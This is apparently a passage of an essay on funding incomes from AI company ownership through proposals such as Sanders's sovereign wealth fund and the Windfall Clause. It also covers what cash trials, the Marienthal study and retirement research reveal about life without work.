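
A single person in the United States might live modestly on $20,000 a year, somewhat above the official poverty line of about $16,000. To provide that income, a fund that pays out 3 percent a year would need about $667,000 per person ($20,000 / 0.03).

For comparison, The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market. OpenAI most recently sought a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a half stake in the largest American AI companies would be worth $7 trillion. The table divides the company values among 342 million Americans.

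| | Value per person | Yearly income at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund needed for a modest living | $667,000 | $20,000 |
| Norway's fund | $410,000 | $12,300 |
| Alaska's fund | $124,000 | $3,700 |
| Half of the largest US AI companies | $20,500 | $610 |
| All of Anthropic and OpenAI | $8,800 | $260 |

Even Norway's fund would provide only about three fifths of a modest living. The United States would need a fund of $228 trillion to provide a full one, which is more than the total wealth of American households (about $180 trillion in late 2025). A half share in the AI companies would have to become 33 times as valuable to reach that size, which would take 25 years if it grew 15 percent a year after paying dividends.

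The result depends heavily on the 3 percent payout rate. At Alaska's rate of 5 percent, $400,000 per person would be enough, and Norway already has that. But if a fund pays out 5 percent while earning only 3 percent after inflation, it loses a third of its real value in twenty years.

AI might also raise returns. If investments earned 20 percent after inflation, $100,000 per person would provide $20,000 a year, and Alaska's fund would already be large enough. But a fund that pays out everything it earns stops growing. If the economy grew 15 percent a year, the fund's share of the economy would shrink to about a sixteenth of its original size in twenty years. People would keep their income but lose relative power. To prevent this, the fund would have to reinvest most of its return, so it would need to be larger from the start.

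### Proposals to share ownership of AI

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would use a one-time tax to take half the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in a public fund. The threshold for inclusion is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shareholder votes to block company decisions that harm the public. At first the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. In one survey, 69 percent of respondents supported a transfer of this size (Stanciuc, 2026), but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

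In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and doesn't specify who would finance the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to an earlier suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies above a certain size pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares.

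If the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 28. This is much slower than Sanders's plan, but a yearly tax would also cover companies founded later. A one-time transfer would give the public shares only in today's companies, leaving it like the landowners who held farms while other people built factories.

Altman has also suggested a smaller stake, with OpenAI and its competitors each giving 5 percent of their shares to a national fund. Deutscher (2026) reports OpenAI's part of this proposal in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. According to the Financial Times, the talks were preliminary and Congress would probably have to approve any deal. A 5 percent stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic is worth about $440 per American and would pay each person about $13 a year.

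President Trump has also spoken in favour of a public stake. But Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, writes that the administration has made little progress on the national fund that Trump suggested in February 2025. It has instead made about 30 separate investments, totalling $27 billion, in companies such as Intel. Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

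The Windfall Clause takes a voluntary approach. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, defined relative to world output. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any annual profits above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If it made $2 trillion in profit one year, it would give away $160 billion, or about $20 for every person on Earth. A company might sign because the promise costs nothing unless it becomes enormously rich, and signing would win it some goodwill immediately.

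No leading AI company is known to have signed. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, while the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares. A promise like this is therefore reliable only if somebody has the right to enforce it when the company wants to change the terms.

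In 2024 Altman also suggested giving everyone a share of computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. No government has adopted this. If each person received a fixed amount of compute, it would become a tiny part of the economy as total compute grew, like wages in Restrepo's model. A fixed percentage would grow with the total, but someone would have to keep taking it from the companies that build the data centres.

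Critics doubt that oil funds are a good model. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too different from the industries that usually finance such funds. Alaska and Norway, for example, sold their oil for cash, which they could spread across thousands of investments. An AI fund would hold shares in a few companies that might never make much profit. Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in value. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if they lost half their value, a 5 percent dividend would also fall by half.

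Public ownership could also weaken regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation. A government that owned half of the industry would lose money whenever it slowed the industry down, and voters might oppose a safety law that would shrink their dividend.

### Cash, shares people can sell, and shares held in common

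Scott Stanford objects in The Information that the American plans give shares to the government without explaining how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it. This is unfair to Sanders, whose plan includes a yearly payment, but it does matter whether people receive cash, shares of their own, or a stake in a fund that nobody can divide.

Cash is the simplest option for people who need to pay rent, and they can't lose next year's payment by making a bad decision this year. But cash gives them no vote in any company, and a legislature can easily reduce the payments, as happened in Alaska.

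Shares that people own individually are harder to take back. Semafor reports that Altman has considered combining Alaska's model with Trump Accounts, in which the government invests $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. But governments can still take individually owned assets, as Argentina's did in 2008 when it took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion and promised state pensions in return.

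People can also sell their shares too early. Shares worth $40,000 that grew 7 percent a year would be worth about $155,000 after twenty years, but someone who had just lost a job might have to sell them at once. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply for cash, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

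A ban on sales would prevent this. In 1971 the United States gave Alaska's indigenous people shares in new corporations that owned land and money, and prohibited them from selling the shares for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Children born after 1971 didn't automatically receive shares, so many depended on inheriting them or on the corporation issuing more. An AI scheme could avoid this by returning each person's shares to a common pool at death and giving every newborn a new set.

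A fund held in common includes newborns automatically, and nobody can sell their part of it in an emergency. InvestmentNews' *Would a sovereign wealth fund work in the US?* quotes the policy analyst Matt Bruenig, who cites Norway as evidence that a society can collectively own three quarters of its non-housing wealth without damaging its economy.

The main danger is that a few officials would control the votes. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote half of the shares in America's largest AI companies. A president who filled it with loyalists could gain great influence over companies that might produce most of the country's output. Norway reduces this danger by buying small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, but a fund meant to control how companies use AI can't do the same.

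The safest arrangement would probably combine the three. A common fund could hold most of the shares, a constitution could guarantee each resident a fixed part of its payout in cash, and citizens themselves could decide how the fund cast some of its votes. A government that wanted to cut people off would have to overcome several protections at once.

### People in countries without AI companies

The Sanders and OpenAI plans would pay Americans, although AI could replace workers everywhere. If the world's 8.2 billion people equally owned the largest American AI companies, which are worth $14 trillion, each person would own about $1,700 and receive about $51 a year at 3 percent. That would raise the income of someone living on $2.15 a day by 6 or 7 percent.

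Norway's fund buys shares all over the world, which shows that a country can own part of the AI industry without having large AI companies of its own. But Norway had oil to sell, and most poor countries have no such surplus. By the time AI earned enough to support their people, shares in AI companies might cost far more than they do now.

A government with cheap energy or important minerals could ask for shares, rather than a one-time payment, in return for letting a company build a data centre or a mine. Other governments could buy shares with the revenue from a token tax. The Windfall Clause could help countries that have nothing to bargain with, if companies signed it and the money went to people everywhere.

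Foreign shares also depend on the goodwill of the country where the company is based. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. A country whose people lived on dividends from American AI companies could lose that income in a serious dispute with the United States, and its own constitution couldn't prevent that.

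## Life without a job: what cash trials and unemployment studies found

Even a payment that no government could stop would replace only the wage. People who lose their jobs can lose money, the work itself, and the knowledge that somebody needs what they do. A person can have some of these without the others. A lottery winner who keeps her job gains money without losing the other two. A retired man with a good pension has no job, but his daughter may rely on him to collect her children from school. A clerk whose employer keeps him on out of kindness has both pay and work, but may suspect that nobody needs what he does.

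If unemployment hurts people mainly because they lose income, a secure income would solve most of the problem. If it hurts them mainly because they have nothing to do, they would also need other activities. If it hurts them mainly because they are not needed, even a well-paid life full of hobbies might disappoint them.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

OpenAI helped to pay for the most detailed American trial of unconditional cash. It provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman had often said that some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaces workers.

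*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, 58 percent of whom had a job at the start. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent.

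In the revised results of September 2025, people on $1,000 a month worked about 1.4 hours a week less than those on $50. Most of them probably didn't change their hours. Their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, which would reduce average hours by about 1.6 a week if each job were 40 hours, so the few extra people without jobs can account for the whole difference. The exact drop in employment is uncertain, since it was 2.2 points in surveys alone and 6.6 in employers' reports to the state, which leave out most gig work.

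Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and those with jobs didn't find better ones. They became more interested in starting a business, but few started one. Vivalt and colleagues see the shift from work to leisure as a drawback because other productive activity didn't make up for the lost work, but extra time with friends isn't a failure if the question is whether people would live well.

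But the leisure brought no lasting increase in happiness. Recipients' well-being was higher than the control group's in the first year but no different in the second and third. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. Recipients were also more likely to report a health problem or disability that limited their work (about 32 percent, compared with 28 percent of the control group), though the difference was no longer significant near the end of the trial. They may have reported more problems because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses.

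The fading well-being is weak evidence about life without work, because most people who had jobs kept them. They may have got used to the money, almost all of which they spent. *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, draws on more than 250 American pilots and concludes that cash helps most during transitions, such as a birth or a serious illness. Losing an occupation to machines would also be a transition, so payments might help most in the first year or two afterwards.

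Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer, and everyone there receives it. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar job markets before the payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

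Jones and Marinescu think some people may have worked less while others found jobs in the shops and restaurants where Alaskans spent the money. In an automated economy, machines might do that extra work instead. The dividend is also small. In 2019 it was $1,606, about a seventh of the extra money that Vivalt and colleagues' participants received in a year. So a modest permanent payment doesn't make people stop working in large numbers, but the Alaskan evidence doesn't tell us what people would do with a payment large enough to live on.

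### Marienthal after the factory closed

In Marienthal, a village near Vienna, people lost their work and most of their income at the same time. The village's textile factory had been shut for about two years when a team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld arrived. The historian Nathan Marcus writes that Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested studying the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary.

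The fieldwork ran from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study* (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria). The researchers kept files on all 478 families, recorded the life histories of 62 people and had 80 people account for their day hour by hour. Forty families also wrote down their meals, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). The team ran a free medical service and a gymnastics course, which helped the villagers and let the researchers observe them.

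*Marienthal*, published by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel in 1933, surprised people who expected the unemployed to use their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent despite a cheap rate for the unemployed. Weeds covered the paths of the village park, and nobody pulled them up.

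The researchers watched from a hidden window as 100 people walked along the main street. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice. The men's time sheets contained hour-long entries for tasks that take five minutes, and one man wrote of his late morning, "in the meantime midday comes around".

Jahoda and colleagues judged that 70 percent of families in Marienthal were resigned, 23 percent were unbroken and 7 percent had broken down. There was no sign of revolution, which counts against Jedlička's expectation that people who lose their work to AI would resist, although some of Marienthal's most energetic people had already emigrated.

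Poverty explains part of the apathy. Relief payments averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and when a cat disappeared, its owner assumed that somebody had eaten it. Attitudes also varied with income. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting women and children as fractions), resigned families had 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic families 19. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a few families were so poor because the father drank.

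The relief system also enforced idleness, because anyone who did paid work could lose their relief. One man lost his after earning a little by playing the mouth organ. A secure, unconditional income would remove both the hunger and this rule, so Marienthal is a much harsher case than a rich automated economy would be.

Comparing the women of Marienthal with the men helps separate some of the causes. Many of the women had lost the same factory jobs and were just as poor, but they still had children to feed and clothes to mend. Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Their days kept their structure, and only 5 of the 32 women on the main street stopped twice or more.

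Many women were needed at home but still wanted to go back to the factory, even though housework after a shift used to keep them up half the night. They said they missed the company and the change of scene as well as the money.

### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. People take a job to earn money, but it also gives them five things they may not notice until they lose them:

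- **Time structure:** fixed hours that divide up the day and the week.
- **Social contact:** regular dealings with people outside the family.
- **Shared purpose:** the sense of being useful to others and part of something larger.
- **Status:** a recognised place in society.
- **Activity:** goals from outside that make people get up and do things.

She thought hobbies and volunteering could supply some of this, but rarely enough. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory by combining 106 studies. The first column below shows, in standard deviations, how much more of each thing employed people reported than unemployed people did. The second shows how much better someone's mental health tends to be if they have one standard deviation more of that thing and the same amount of everything else.

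| | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two columns shows roughly how much each loss contributes. Money accounts for 0.15 of a total of about 0.46, or just under a third. Status contributes about a quarter, time structure about a fifth and shared purpose about a sixth. If these links were causal, a secure income alone would repair about a third of the damage that the table accounts for.

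The links between these six things and mental health may not be causal, since someone who is depressed is more likely to lose a job and to feel useless. Together, the six explain only 19 percent of the differences in people's mental health. But the theory applies beyond interesting careers. In Germany, *The need for work* found that even unskilled manual workers reported more structure, contact, purpose and activity than people without jobs.

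Homemakers are an exception. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between them and employed people on any of the five, which fits what happened to the women of Marienthal. But there were few studies of homemakers, and many parents at home today are on leave from a job they expect to go back to.

### What lottery winners and pensioners add

Lottery winners gain money without losing their jobs. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their earnings only modestly. Vivalt and colleagues say the effect in their own trial was arguably larger, but smaller than another study found among American lottery winners. When Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years later, large-prize winners remained more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

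Unearned money doesn't generally ruin people, and its benefits can last longer than they did in the American trial. But most lottery winners kept working, which may partly explain their satisfaction.

Pensioners have stopped working but usually have a steady income. Paul and colleagues found that pensioners had much less social contact and activity than employed people, and that overall they lacked the five benefits Jahoda attributed to work almost as much as unemployed people did. If lacking these benefits were enough to make people miserable, retired people should be miserable too.

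*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed Germans into retirement between 1984 and 2009. On average, people who retired from a job were as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who had been unemployed for a long time became considerably more satisfied when they retired, although their daily routine and income hardly changed.

Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to other people's expectations. Society expects a healthy 55-year-old to have a job, so one who doesn't feels like a failure. Once he is officially retired, nobody expects him to work. He also no longer has to apply for jobs, which could account for some of the relief. In support of their explanation, they cite research showing that the gap in satisfaction between workers and the unemployed is smaller in regions with high unemployment, and where fewer local voters support cutting unemployment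 benefits.

This is the best evidence that much of the pain of unemployment comes from stigma, which might disappear if nobody had to work. Hetschko and colleagues also found that a long spell of unemployment just before retirement did not make people less satisfied afterwards, which counts against the idea that pensioners are content because they feel they have earned their rest. But most of these pensioners had presumably worked at some point, unlike a 20-year-old who never expects to have a job.

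An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh suggests that work has value beyond its pay, even where few people have jobs and the stigma of unemployment is therefore an unlikely explanation. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly gave some of 745 Rohingya refugees a weekly cash payment and others a job that paid the same amount. The job improved well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those with jobs were willing to go on working for a while without pay. However, people in a camp have very little else to do, so the same job might be worth much less to someone who can garden, play on a football team and afford to travel.

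### Why the question is still open

None of these studies observed people who were well off, permanently free from work, and surrounded by others in the same position. Participants in the American trial each received $12,000 a year and knew the payments would stop after three years. The $36,000 total is a small fraction of what the same annual payment would be worth if it were permanent. Many more people might leave their jobs if they had a permanent income, especially one large enough to live on.

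The people who did stop working also lived among people who hadn't. Someone who is free on a Tuesday afternoon has little company if their friends are all at work. If everyone were free, leisure could be much more sociable, and clubs, teams and choirs might grow.

Marienthal is a reason not to assume that joblessness is easier to live with when it is common. Three quarters of its families lived on unemployment payments, so people had little reason to feel like the odd one out, but their clubs still shrank. They were also poor, hoped to get their old jobs back, and had grown up expecting to work. A generation that grew up with money and different expectations might do much better, but nobody has been able to test that.

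### Keynes, Danaher and the need to be needed

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that people would then have to learn how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared the change would at first cause a kind of general nervous breakdown, because people had trained themselves for so long to strive and not to enjoy. To ease it, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

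Keynes was roughly right about incomes but wrong about hours, since a full-time job still takes 35 to 40 hours a week in most rich countries. People kept finding new things to buy, and Keynes himself noted that the desire to outdo others may have no limit, so his optimism about leisure remains untested. His fear of a breakdown looks reasonable after Marienthal, but the contentment of German pensioners suggests that many people can learn to live without work.

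In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people, because employers control much of their lives in return for uncertain and unequal rewards. He would be glad to see machines take it over, but he warns that people may lose the sense that their actions make any difference if AI cures the diseases and makes the discoveries.

Danaher's preferred answer is a life built around activities whose goals people choose for themselves. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A chess player can develop skill, friendships and a lifelong ambition even though a chess program on a phone could beat her. Besides board games, Danaher also includes crafts, sports and imaginary worlds.

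About 80 Marienthal men went to the Workmen's Club each day, mostly to play cards and chess, and Jahoda and colleagues thought this differed little from sitting at home. Danaher could fairly reply that hungry men waiting for a factory to reopen are in no state to enjoy chess. The theatre club's manager also complained that its actors had lost their enthusiasm, which suggests that people may need some security and hope before they can take play seriously.

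Others think people need to contribute something that matters to someone else. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things besides pay that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. They think society should distribute these fairly, partly because people without an unconditional income have to work and have little chance to find them elsewhere. A secure income would weaken that reason, because people could then find excellence in a game, community in a choir and recognition from an audience.

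Contribution is harder to replace, because someone else has to benefit from what you do. Restrepo's model implies that economic output would barely change if everyone stopped working, but a person can still matter to someone without mattering to the economy. A child may want her father to read her a bedtime story even if a machine might do the voices better. This kind of being needed could survive full automation, though people without family or close friends would have much less of it.

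### Schools, care, civic roles and protected jobs

On Keynes's view, schools would teach people to enjoy music, conversation and the countryside, which they now often treat as extras. On Danaher's, they would help each pupil find a demanding pursuit and get good at it. If being needed matters most, pupils should also practise looking after others, for example by teaching younger children or visiting old people. All three kinds of schooling would need a new case for public funding once education no longer raised wages.

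The belief that we are needed has its strongest support in care, because people value sympathy more when they think it comes from a human. On Danaher's view, it would be better for machines to do the lifting and cleaning so that relatives can choose how to spend their time together. But free time alone won't make people share care fairly. When 100 men in Marienthal described their mornings, only 6 had spent them mainly looking after children. A society that relied on care to give people purpose would have to encourage men to do more of it.

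Civic roles could give people both a purpose and some power. If a court can't reach a verdict without a jury, it needs jurors however capable its software is. The same would be true of police and tax office posts reserved for humans. Someone who shares Danaher's dislike of compulsory work might still accept a few weeks of such service a year, and Keynes's short shifts would suit it.

Governments could also create jobs or reserve them for people. Austria's employment service tried this from October 2020 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, by offering a subsidised job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, found that participants had more income, security, status, social contact, shared purpose and structure to their time, but that their physical health didn't change.

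So a job can help people even if the state created it for their benefit. But these participants also escaped the stigma of unemployment in a country where most people work, and there was still useful work for them to do. Once machines could do everything better, a protected job might feel like a pretence. It would feel less like one if the people served wanted a human, as with a nurse at a deathbed, than if they preferred a machine, as with a clerk who types in forms by hand.
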